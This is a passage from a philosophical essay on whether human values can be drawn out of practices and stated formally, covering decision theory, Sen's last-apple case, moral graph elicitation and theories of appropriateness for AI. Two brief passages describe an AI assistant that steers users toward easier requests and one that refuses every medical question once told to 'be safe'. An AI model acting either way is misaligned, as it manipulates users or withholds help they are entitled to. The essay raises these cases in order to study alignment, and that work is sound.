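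The villagers can now argue about the norm, which they couldn't easily do before. Someone might ask, as Plato does in the *Republic*, whether you ought to return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad. The villagers will probably say no and change the rule. Brandom's own example, borrowed from the British philosopher Michael Dummett, is "Boche", an abusive word for Germans. People who used it went from thinking someone was German to thinking they were unusually cruel. They might never have noticed this inference, but once somebody states it, others can ask for the evidence, and anyone who rejects the inference has good reason to stop using the word.

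Brandom can accept the regress and still allow extraction because people don't have to state everything at once. Whatever the villagers say about borrowing, they rely on an unstated understanding of words such as "borrow" and "return". They can explain what they mean by "borrow", but only by relying on their understanding of other words. Similarly, a dictionary can define any word in English, but only for readers who already know some of the others. The regress shows that some norms will always remain implicit, but not that there is a particular norm people can never state.

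This seems to be the best answer to anyone who concludes directly from the example of Wittgenstein's pupil that nobody can put values into words, but it has limits. Brandom wrote mainly about inferences, and a surgeon who feels that an abdomen is rigid may not be inferring anything. She can tell a student what follows from the rigidity, but the student still has to learn to feel it. Brandom also did not promise that the villagers would ever arrive at a short list of rules that needed no more exceptions.

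### Whether putting a value into words changes it

If the villagers had cared about lending slightly differently after stating their rule, it would be hard to say whether they had drawn out their old norm or made a new one. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought this happened with the values people care about most. He used "strong evaluation" to mean judging some desires worthier than others, not merely stronger. According to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, the term first appeared in his 1976 paper "Responsibility for Self", which he later revised as "What Is Human Agency?".

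One of Taylor's examples in that essay is a man trying to control his weight. At first he sees this as a matter of dignity and feels degraded when he overeats. Then someone persuades him that he is only giving up one satisfaction to get a larger one. Taylor thought the struggle itself would then become a different experience. A new description can also expose a mistake. Suppose a woman believes she is indignant about a colleague's unfair promotion, then realises she is envious. Carrigan (2024), in *Seeing my response under the new description allows me to experience it*, quotes a passage, apparently Taylor's, in which applying the right description to such a case of self-deception gives "appalled self-correction its full force".

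Taylor didn't think people make up their values by choosing or describing them. He discussed a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) also describes. A student in occupied Paris has to decide whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French. Sartre argued that reasoning couldn't settle such a question and that the student simply had to choose. Taylor replied that the student has a dilemma only because both claims already have a hold on him. If he had created them by choosing, he could end the dilemma by declaring one void.

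A description can therefore be right or wrong, and Taylor held that some descriptions are more faithful than others. So it may be possible to draw out someone's values, but it is difficult to check whether this has happened. Once the man has learned to think of his diet as a choice between satisfactions, this description will fit how he feels, even if it badly misdescribed how he felt before. His agreement now is poor evidence that anyone has drawn out the value he started with.

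Railton had noticed a similar problem with ideal advisers. He conceded that giving people full information might disturb the desires one hoped to discover, just as asking people about their preferences tends to affect their answers. He wasn't much troubled by this, and thought that anyone who attributes interests to people should try to allow for the disturbance. For the man on the diet, one could look at what he did before anyone talked to him, or offer him both descriptions and see whether he keeps to the same one a month later.

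Taylor's claim is a good reason to distrust someone's first statement of a value, particularly if another person suggested the words. It would make it impossible to extract values only if a value changed again every time the person tried to restate it, which we have little reason to expect. The envious woman's feelings change when she finds the right word, but she doesn't then need another word for the change. Philosophers who favour wide reflective equilibrium can also welcome such changes, since they expect people to revise what they care about as they reflect.

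### Whether judgements about cases are evidence

Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, objects to the method itself. He thinks philosophers who test a principle against cases treat their judgements as evidence for it, as a scientist treats observations. But people defend factual claims and moral claims in different ways. If you say there is a raccoon in the house, I can ask how you know, and you can point to the paw prints, which are evidence of the raccoon but not the reason it is there. If you say it would be wrong to tell Jones a certain story, I will ask why, and you may give the reason it would be wrong, which is that it would hurt her feelings.

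The objection works against principles that merely fit the cases. The history teacher could have decided that all students should sit exams under the same conditions unless they are blind. That principle agrees with her judgement about the blind student but doesn't explain it. Daniels had a similar worry about principles that match people's judgements by accident, which was one reason he wanted independent support from background theories. However, the teacher didn't choose her revised principle just because it fitted. She asked why the printed paper would be unfair, and her answer was the sort of reason Makin asks for.

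Makin also argues that people are generally right to reject any principle that summarises their judgements if it conflicts with a verdict they hold strongly. If so, the teacher could use her principle to summarise her views but not to correct them. She didn't hold her view about handwriting strongly, so that case doesn't refute him. But if she had been certain that untidy students deserved lower marks, she would still have owed them an explanation of what neatness has to do with history. If she couldn't find one, her certainty would be a weak defence of the marks.

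Makin could agree that she should change her mind, but say she should do so because neatness is irrelevant to history, not because of a principle. That may be true, but her reason also applies to eyesight, spelling and a violinist's appearance, and when she states it broadly enough to cover them all, she restates the principle. Makin's objection therefore rules out a careless way of extracting values, but not a more careful one.

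This reply doesn't give the teacher a principle she will never have to revise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is highly unlikely that anyone will find a moral theory from which people can confidently deduce what to do in every concrete case, because reflection on a new case can always count against the theory. Suppose one of her best students does badly on an exam the day after his father's death. She isn't trying to test how well he copes with grief, so on her principle his grief shouldn't affect his mark, but she can't give him marks for answers he didn't write. She might let him retake the exam in a month, but she would then have to decide what to say to a student who wants a second attempt because he was nervous.

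## The opposing view that values can be stated formally

A decision theorist would ask the history teacher to compare ways the case might end, rather than to state a principle about grief and nerves, and would use her answers to give each ending a number. If this works, the numbers reflect how she weighs fairness, compassion and anything else she cares about, even if she can't put any of it into words. They also seem to separate her values from teaching completely, since they include no description of exams.

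### How preferences become numbers

Suppose the case of the grieving student could end in three ways. The best, A, is that the exam board lets him sit the paper again. The worst, C, is that he fails the course. B is in between: the teacher gives him a mark based on his coursework. She can settle for B or appeal to the board, which will lead to A if she wins and C if she loses. She decides that B is exactly as good as an appeal with a 0.6 chance of success. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, the utility of B is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.6.

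In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone's preferences yield numbers like these if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, including gambles, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Continuity: preferences vary smoothly with probabilities, so some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
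- Independence: if the person prefers A to B, they still prefer A when both options carry the same chance of ending in some third outcome instead.

The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. According to the theorem, a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a utility function such that they prefer one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

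Suppose the teacher rates a fourth outcome, an oral exam, at 0.8, meaning that she considers it as good as a 0.8 chance of A. The coursework mark is as good to her as a 0.6 chance of A. Now consider a gamble that is equally likely to end in either one. Under independence, she can replace each outcome with its equivalent chance of A, so the whole gamble is as good as a 0.7 chance of A. She should therefore prefer the gamble to the coursework mark alone, even though nobody had asked her about this gamble before.

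The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 given to the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale, so the 0.6 doesn't mean that a coursework mark is 60 per cent as fair as a second exam. If A had 100 and C had 20, B would get 68. On either scale, the step from C to B is one and a half times the step from B to A, and only comparisons of this kind are meaningful. Another teacher might put B at 0.9, either because he thinks coursework marks are fairer or because he hates taking risks with a student's future. We can't tell which from the number alone, and the theorem gives no way to compare his 0.9 with her 0.6.

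The theorem also guarantees only that a utility function exists, not that anyone could write it down, so it is compatible with the no-rule claim. McDowell's good person might satisfy all four axioms even if no finite set of rules could capture their judgement. Their utility function might then be an endless list with an entry for every possible outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a bare list of comparisons would be huge and give little or no guidance in new situations. Utility functions are useful in practice because people design them to be compact.

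Von Neumann and Morgenstern also did not specify what an outcome is. "Sitting the paper again" makes sense only where there are exams, so the teacher may be assigning numbers to descriptions that all depend on a practice.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's values or norms. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes his best-known example, a guest at a dinner table. When one apple is left in the basket, she would like it but takes nothing, out of decency. When there are two, she takes one.

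The guest's choices break a standard condition of consistency, which says that someone who picks an option from a larger menu should also pick it from any smaller menu that still includes it. She takes an apple when she can have that apple, another apple or nothing, but she takes nothing when the other apple is gone. There is nothing wrong with her choices, but no ranking of "apple" and "nothing" fits both of them, so no utility function does either.

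Good manners can even make preferences cyclical. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes a guest who chooses between two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one.

The usual fix is to describe the options more fully, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving another" count as different options. Sen's guest most prefers taking an apple and leaving another, then taking nothing, then taking the last apple. She could assign these utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, which would fit both her choice to take an apple when there are two and her choice to take nothing when there is only one.

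Bossert and Suzumura repair the case differently, leaving the options alone and listing the choices that the norm forbids. Each entry pairs a menu with an option the guest may not take from it. Here the list has a single entry, which forbids taking the apple when the only alternative is nothing. The guest then chooses her favourite among the remaining options, so she can prefer apples to nothing the whole time. They prove which patterns of choice fit a ranking once someone has supplied the list. They place almost no restrictions on the list, so their method works equally well for a silly norm.

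Either repair makes the guest's choices consistent, so Sen's case doesn't show that her values resist formal treatment. The new description doesn't mention manners, since anyone who can count can check whether an apple is the last one. But the norm comes in when the theorist decides that the number of apples matters and the colour of the bowl doesn't. A theorist who had never eaten in company might learn this by watching enough dinners, but would have no reason to guess it in advance.

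The repair may also fail in another house. Suppose the same polite guest visits a family who think that leaving food insults the cook. She takes the last apple, and the theorist has to add a fact about the family to the description. The theorist could instead write "taking an apple politely", which would work in both houses, but only someone who knew each family's manners could apply it. So the theorist can use a plain description that anyone can apply but that fails elsewhere, or a thick concept that works everywhere but takes local knowledge to apply. This supports a mild version of the insider claim but not the strict version, because an outsider could ask both families about their manners.

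Not every redescription brings in a norm. In another of Sen's examples, someone would go to a distant acquaintance's home for tea, but would stay away if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor learns something about the host from the added option. To describe this choice, the theorist only has to record what the visitor believes about the likely consequences of going, as any decision theorist would.

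### How finely to describe an outcome

The British philosopher John Broome raised a more general problem with redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences are circular. Splitting "home" into "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down the mountains" makes them consistent, because Maurice likes the first of these best and the second least.

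But the same way of redescribing outcomes can make anyone's preferences consistent. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb who wants only a good return, but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb seems plainly irrational, but he can reply that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes. If theorists accept this, transitivity rules out no preferences, so calling a person consistent gives us no information about them.

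Broome proposed that theorists should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, while the name of the other company on offer presumably isn't. This seems right, but it means that a theorist can't apply the axioms without judging what it is reasonable to care about. Broome welcomed this conclusion and used it against moderate followers of Hume, who hold that a preference can be irrational only if it conflicts with other preferences.

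Under Broome's rule, a theorist may treat the last apple as a different option from other apples only if being the last one gives the guest a good reason to leave it. To judge this, the theorist has to understand the manners at that table and think them worth respecting. The repair therefore reintroduces the practice's norm, though perhaps through a more general reason, such as consideration for the other guests.

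The American philosopher James Dreier tried to avoid this conclusion by asking about choices that a person could never face. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "home, having turned down Rome", because anyone choosing between home and the mountains isn't turning down Rome. But he can imagine which he would prefer. If he doesn't prefer home even when staying there wouldn't be cowardly, his preferences are still intransitive, so transitivity still rules something out. Filipović objects that Herb could easily have imaginary preferences to match his real ones, and that these would make his circular preferences look no better.

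Mamou argues that decision theorists already assume that a description contains everything relevant to the person choosing, and that a separate theory should judge descriptions. Filipović replies that the pairing of shares is relevant to Herb, so Mamou's defence depends entirely on the separate theory. That theory would have to include claims about what is cowardly and why it matters, and these often vary with the setting. Filipović suggests that theorists might do better to stop splitting outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains.

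Filipović seems to be right that no purely formal rule will distinguish Maurice from Herb. How much this matters depends on what one wants from the theory. The axioms can expose a conflict among the teacher's preferences without any theory of good teaching, provided that someone has described her options sensibly. But assigning numbers to her preferences does not remove the need to understand teaching.

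### Recording which reasons matter

*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) probably gives the best formal answer to Sen, because it includes the guest's reasons in the model. Dietrich and List assume that people see each option as a bundle of properties and attend to only some of those properties. For example, a shopper may care whether a yoghurt is low in fat but not how many letters are on the label.

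The model has two parts. One is a function M, which assigns to each context K the properties that matter to the person there. The other is a ranking of bundles of properties, which stays the same in every context. If P(x, K) is the set of all the properties that option x has in context K, the person sees x as the bundle

P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

which contains only the properties of x that matter in K. The person then chooses the option whose bundle ranks highest. A property may belong to the option itself, such as being big. It may belong to the context, such as the presence of chocolate, or depend on both, such as being the last fruit of its kind.

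One version of Sen's guest, "Polite Pauline", cares about size and politeness. A fruit counts as polite if it isn't the last of its kind. She ranks any polite fruit above any impolite one, and bigger fruit above smaller fruit when they are equally polite. Offered two small apples and a big banana, she sees two bundles of {small, polite} and one of {big}, and takes an apple. "Weak-willed William" has the same ranking, but the smell of chocolate makes him stop caring about politeness, so he takes the banana if someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear to the basket.

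A theorist who merely redescribed the options could make both guests consistent, but could no longer distinguish good manners from weakness of will. Dietrich and List can also predict what Pauline will do with fruit she has never seen, and they don't have to treat a slice of cake as a different option whenever it stops being the largest on the plate.

Dietrich and List acknowledge a version of Broome's problem. If a theorist may use any property at all, including "being this option in this context", the model fits every possible pattern of choice and so explains none of them. A theorist therefore has to begin with a limited list of plausible properties, which the mathematics does not supply. They compare this list to the background assumptions of any other science.

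Dietrich and List's model can represent Dancy's holism about reasons. Because it ranks whole bundles of properties, it can place a funny remark above a dull one but a funny, offensive remark below one that is merely offensive. It can also represent McDowell's silencing, because danger can be left out of M(K) once courage clearly requires a person to stand firm.

However, the model doesn't explain how a good person knows what belongs in M(K), which was McDowell's main interest. A theorist can fill in the function after watching Pauline, but to extend it to an unfamiliar context, the theorist has to find a feature it shares with earlier contexts and decide that this feature matters. The ranking may also be enormous, since twenty properties that an option can have or lack produce more than a million bundles. Pauline's ranking is short because her manners are simple, and they would be wrong in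 the house where leaving food insults the cook.

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likes the model of preferences but doubts that it explains what a reason is. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee happens to come in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A theorist who assumed you cared only about the cup's colour would predict the same choice. The theorist could rule out that explanation by saying that the colour isn't your reason, but would already have to understand what reasons are to say so.

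Serving the coffee in a blue cup would soon show whether someone wants the coffee or the cup. But the properties of a practice are often harder to separate. In a chess club, the strongest play usually wins the prizes, so a player's choices over many years might not show whether they love the game or the prizes. Dietrich and List would let the theorist ask the player, which seems sensible, but the theorist then relies on what the player can say about chess.

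### Options that no single scale can rank

A utility function also requires completeness, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Many philosophers doubt this. In *The possibility of parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) discusses the choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Someone might know a lot about both and still not think either would be better for them. Completeness would then require the two careers to be equally good.

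The small-improvement argument is meant to show that two options may not be equally good even when neither is better. Suppose neither accounting nor skydiving is the better career for someone. If accounting has a utility of 0.6, skydiving must also have 0.6. A slightly higher salary then raises accounting to 0.61, so the person should now prefer it. But people who find such choices hard don't usually find that a small pay rise settles them. If the better-paid job is still not better than skydiving, the original job and skydiving were not equally good, and no pair of numbers can represent how they compare.

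One reply is that one career is better but the person doesn't know which. This must be true sometimes, especially when the person has never tried one of them. Chang denies in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that such ignorance explains all the hard cases. Broome thinks that it may be vague which option is better, just as it is vague whether some men are bald.

Chang herself thinks the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She uses a separate chain argument to show that they are comparable at all. Applied to the two careers, it starts with a skydiving job so badly paid and dangerous that accounting is plainly better. The skydiving job then improves in tiny steps until it becomes the attractive career in the original choice. If no tiny step can turn two comparable careers into incomparable ones, the careers at the end must be comparable too.

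Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". The argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which a single grain of sand must be a heap, because removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. This is a serious objection to the chaining argument, but it does not affect the small-improvement argument. Someone trying to assign utilities has the same difficulty whether the careers are on a par or incomparable.

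Values can lack a common measure even when people can state them without mentioning any practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who could stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. Freedom and security are both very abstract values. Incomparability therefore counts against putting every value on one scale, not against abstracting values from practices.

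Theorists can respond by dropping completeness and giving a person several utility functions instead of one. The person prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree. For example:

| Option | Function that stresses security | Function that stresses excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Accounting with a pay rise | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Skydiving | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Both functions favour the pay rise, but they disagree about skydiving both before and after it, a pattern that a single function couldn't represent. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of functions can represent incomplete preferences that satisfy suitable versions of the other axioms. The set doesn't tell the person which career to choose, but that is a weakness only if there is a right choice.

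Some defenders of completeness argue that people without it can end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose someone swaps the better-paid accounting job for skydiving, which they don't think is worse. They then swap skydiving for the accounting job at its original, lower pay, which they don't think is worse than skydiving. They have lost the pay rise for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which is never to accept an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Someone following this rule would refuse the second swap. The right choice for them depends on what they had before, much as the right choice for the dinner guest depends on the other apple.

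This answer seems to show that incomplete preferences needn't be irrational. People also seem to choose as if their preferences were incomplete. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that people are usually willing to weigh their values against one another within a particular context, even if they won't do so in general. The history teacher can trade accuracy against speed when she marks essays without having a set rate for trading good marking against time with her children. A theorist could then represent her values with a complete ranking within each context and no ranking across contexts.

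Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a similar structure for general-purpose AI assistants. An assistant with one utility function covering every context would have an incentive to move its user towards requests that were easier to satisfy. An assistant that did not rank outcomes in different contexts against each other would have no reliable tendency to prefer some contexts to others. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. Still, the proposal shows that values could be stated formally within each practice without one formula that covers every practice.

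### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a deeper objection to utility functions, which would apply even to someone whose preferences were complete. They argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. The history teacher prefers an oral exam to a coursework mark because it would show what the student knows now. The numbers 0.8 and 0.6 record her preference but not her reason. They can be used to work out which gamble she would prefer between outcomes she has already scored. But if a colleague suggests averaging the student's earlier exam marks, that outcome has no number yet. Someone who knew her reason could still make a good guess about whether she would like the idea.

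The same gap makes it hard to infer values from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that fits these purchases assigns apples a higher value than oranges. Another assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Like the two rules for Wittgenstein's pupil, both fit the behaviour so far and differ only in what they predict next. To choose between them, an observer has to assume something about what people plausibly want from fruit.

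As an alternative, they suggest modelling a decision in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. The teacher would first judge each option separately for fairness, kindness and honesty. She would then combine these judgements as far as the situation allowed, perhaps leaving some options unranked, and finally act on the result. They don't think the first-stage judgements are simple measurements. To judge whether a research paper is novel, for example, someone has to compare it with what the field already knows.

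A decision theorist could accept most of this. Expected utility theory describes which preferences are consistent with one another, and its defenders needn't claim that it explains where preferences come from. The three stages are also a formal model, and a utility function could still summarise the result whenever the teacher managed to rank everything. So Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a strong case against treating preferences as values, but not against stating values formally.

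The example of novelty also shows that people can formalise a value without separating it from its practice. A programmer might write an exact procedure for scoring the novelty of mathematics papers, but it would have to compare each paper with existing mathematics. The procedure would be exact but still tied to mathematics, as the rule for castling is tied to chess.

In a research brief for the Technical University of Munich, Li extends the argument to groups. Li criticizes developers of AI systems for relying on preferences without discussing what they represent, and also for relying on them at all. Nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and on speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus more on accurate diagnosis and treatment. Both accept the same general principles, such as respect for autonomy, and pooling their preferences could hide the difference between them. Li also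 warns that asking communities to work out their own norms for AI puts the burden on them, and that the results may depend on whether they have the institutions to do it.

A defender of preferences could keep separate utility functions for nurses and physicians. That would preserve the difference in their choices, but a developer would still have to decide which function to use when a nurse and a physician ask the same system about the same patient. Knowing why the two professions choose differently would help with that decision.

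## Attempts to represent values together with their practices

To record why nurses and physicians choose differently, a developer would need to write down each value, people's reasons for it, and the setting in which they act on it. Some researchers are now trying to do this. Like Raz, they think that reducing a value to what many activities have in common loses a lot, but they believe a fuller description could avoid most of the loss.

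They complain that most work on AI alignment doesn't attempt such a description. Among the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues annotated, 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82 per cent used preferences in place of values. Smart and colleagues also rated each paper's descriptions of values as thick if they placed a value in the life of the people who hold it, or thin if they treated it only as something to calculate with. They rated 66 per cent of the papers thin and 3 per cent thick.

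These percentages are less reliable than they look. Two people annotated each paper, and on thin versus thick they agreed only 52.8 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.239. Smart and colleagues put their average agreement at around 85 per cent, but the figures they give for the separate questions average about 70. The 66 per cent is therefore a rough guess. Thick descriptions are probably rare, though, because raters hardly ever chose "thick", so most of their disagreements must have been over whether a paper was thin or unclear.

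The finding about preferences is more reliable, since raters agreed on that question 85.5 per cent of the time, but the way the papers were selected made this finding more likely. Smart and colleagues started from four heavily cited papers and collected later work that cited them. Those four papers are mostly about training AI systems on people's preferences or feedback, so papers that build on them were likely to treat values as preferences.

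### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues examine what happens to a value as it passes through a series of institutions, which they call a stack. Suppose someone joins a social network for meaningful connection with other people. The company records this as daily active users, its advertisers as views, and its investors as quarterly revenue. Everyone may do their job well, but the company's measure, the first in the series, already leaves out the connection the person wanted.

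Economists know that people's choices can misrepresent what they care about, and some try to correct for this by ignoring choices people make when addicted or badly informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that a ranking of options can't show which choices to ignore. Someone has to decide what counts as addiction, or as enough information, and that requires a view about what is good for people. Even asking about preferences requires such a view. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher might ask whether they would keep a promise under pressure, but only a researcher who already knew what integrity was would think to ask that.

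Many AI developers now write values in plain language instead and rely on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues call this "values-as-text" and test it on the take-home exam. An AI system told to "be helpful to users" faces the same choice as the teacher, and it has to interpret the instruction each time, so its choices may be inconsistent. If the developer adds "but be safe", the system might start refusing every medical question. Plain text can also express things that aren't values. When researchers ask people for their values, some reply with slogans like "Abolish the Police", which may summarize a careful position or only show which side the person is on.

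The complaint about slogans seems stronger than the complaint about interpretation. As Wittgenstein's pupil showed, any further instruction also needs interpreting, so adding structure can't remove the problem entirely. Edelman and colleagues exempt law from their criticism because it includes precedents and procedures for interpretation, but those are written in words too. In effect, they want text with some agreement about what may count as a value and how values bear on one another.

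They propose thick models of value, which constrain what counts as a value without saying which values people should hold, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence. They group the possible constraints under four headings:

- Subject or format: a model might admit only criteria that people consider part of living well. This would exclude "acquiring wealth", which people want for the sake of other things.
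- Connection to practice: a norm might count only if a community really accepts it or uses it to cooperate, and a value only if it came from dealing with a moral situation or if people accept it as justifying what they do.
- Fitness: a value should continue to look good from many standpoints, and a norm should be one that people can justify to each other.
- Improvement: a new value should correct an omission in an older one or show how to balance two others. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might decide that respect for the listener explains when each should come first.

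The tests of connection to practice and of fitness can conflict. The competitive intensity of chess easily passes the connection test but might fail the fitness test, because it looks good mainly to people who play. Honesty easily passes the fitness test, perhaps because it doesn't belong to any one practice. A designer who relied on fitness would therefore tend to select the values that are easiest to separate from their practices, and might lose the ones that thick models were supposed to preserve.

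### How to build a moral graph

Moral graph elicitation is the most detailed attempt so far to apply these ideas. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a trial of the method with 500 Americans, funded by OpenAI. Following Charles Taylor, the paper defines values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open, and may also look for somewhere quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something the person cherishes.

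Klingefjord and colleagues call the things a person looks for in a choice "attentional policies". They define a value as a set of these policies that people often use together and consider part of living well. They write each value on a card with a title, a short summary and a list of what to attend to. This separates values that share a name. One card for honesty lists doubts about a claim that come from the limits of a person's methods. Another lists precise phrasing that lets the listener respond to what the person meant. A third lists physical sensations that show whether the person fully endorses what they are saying.

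Each participant began by choosing one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what an AI system should consider when it answers.

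People usually start with goals, rules or slogans, so the chatbot asks questions to find the values behind them. If a participant states a rule, it may ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If the participant can't say, it may ask about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire and what that person would pay attention to. Once it has a list of these things to pay attention to, it checks that they matter to the participant for more than practical reasons. It then drafts a card, which the participant can edit. In the study, 97 per cent of participants got a card.

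Next, participants compared values. Under Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by the first, they no longer need the second there. This might be because the first value clarifies what mattered about the second, or because it balances the second against something else. Each participant read three short stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each character had become wiser. Participants agreed, for instance, that helping users articulate their own understanding is wiser than giving them a list of different viewpoints.

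When most participants agreed about a pair, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one and labelled it with the context, such as "when advising someone in distress". The cards and arrows make up the moral graph. They then found the leading values in a context using PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, D gains from both judgements, whereas an ordinary vote would count only the direct support for D.

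### What the trial showed

The participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, in which the judgements of wisdom led back to the starting value. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent said they felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value was in a fair position. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an early account of the study, reports that 71 per cent said the process had clarified their thinking.

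People who disagreed about abortion were impressively satisfied with a shared outcome, but the results mostly measure approval, and people can approve of a values card that misses what they care about. People who oppose abortion usually do so for the sake of the unborn child, yet the example criteria that Klingefjord and colleagues give for the conservative side are about helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. These may be real values too, but they leave out what the two sides were arguing about. The researchers checked whether participants who began with more ideological answers were less likely to say that their card expressed what they cared about, and found no correlation. This is somewhat reassuring, but participants may not judge a card well when they have just spent a quarter of an hour agreeing on it with a friendly interviewer.

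The comparisons of wisdom have a similar weakness. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have responded partly to good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using real stories in future. They could also show some participants a story that reverses the change between the same two values. If those participants still said the character had become wiser, the arrow between the values would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the values themselves.

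One result bears on the insider claim. In 60 conversations, a participant said that they had had an abortion or considered one. These participants most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22 per cent of those conversations. As more people's judgements came in, this value rose in the PageRank ranking, although it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Apparently many people without the experience could recognise the value as wise, which would be unexpected under a strict version of the insider claim. But this is one value on one question, and the study does not show independently that it was the wisest.

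The study also didn't train any AI system on the graph. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* raised $5,550 towards fine-tuning an open-source model (training it further on new data). The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* lists a large synthetic moral graph for this purpose as work in progress. When Edelman and colleagues compared the three approaches in December 2025, they still described thick models of value as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. People's approval of a graph is a reason to try training a model on it, but it doesn't show how the model would behave.

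### Fitting the context instead

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), based mainly at Google DeepMind, propose that AI developers stop looking for human values to align systems with and instead make systems behave in ways that suit their setting. For example, cursing may be fine for an assistant that helps write comedy but unacceptable for one that teaches in a kindergarten.

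They base this on a theory of how people behave. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, suggest that people act as if they were answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" They compare this to a language model continuing a piece of text. Someone who walks into a cinema lowers their voice because that is how the pattern goes, without listing the options and scoring each one. The theory is meant to explain five facts about norms:

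- They depend on context.
- Their content is largely arbitrary.
- People mostly follow them automatically.
- They can change quickly.
- People keep them going through approval and disapproval, which can be anything from a frown to a prison sentence.

Some norms, such as laws, are explicit, while others are implicit. For example, people agree about how close is too close to stand to someone in conversation, but they couldn't state a common rule.

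Leibo and colleagues contrast their theory with rational-choice theories, in which the theorist has to supply a person's preferences or rewards. They argue that theirs is simpler because preferences emerge from experience and culture. That seems too generous, because although the theorist no longer has to choose a person's tastes, their model of a person starts with a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which already contains many people's tastes. Leibo and colleagues accept that their theory explains little about where culture first came from.

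The theory's practical advantage is easier to see. In 2016, safety researchers used the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones that someone might have dropped. They thought it would be hard to write a reward that covered all such common-sense constraints. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model can already identify which object is more likely to have an owner, and that a developer can now simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. This also weakens the case against values written as text, because a short instruction can draw on a great deal that the developer hasn't written down.

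Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make four recommendations in *Societal and technological progress*, which sets out the framework for AI policy. AI systems should have much more information about where they are and whom they are dealing with. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use. The systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. And authority over them should be divided among users, developers, platforms and regulators, so that no single body decides what is appropriate everywhere.

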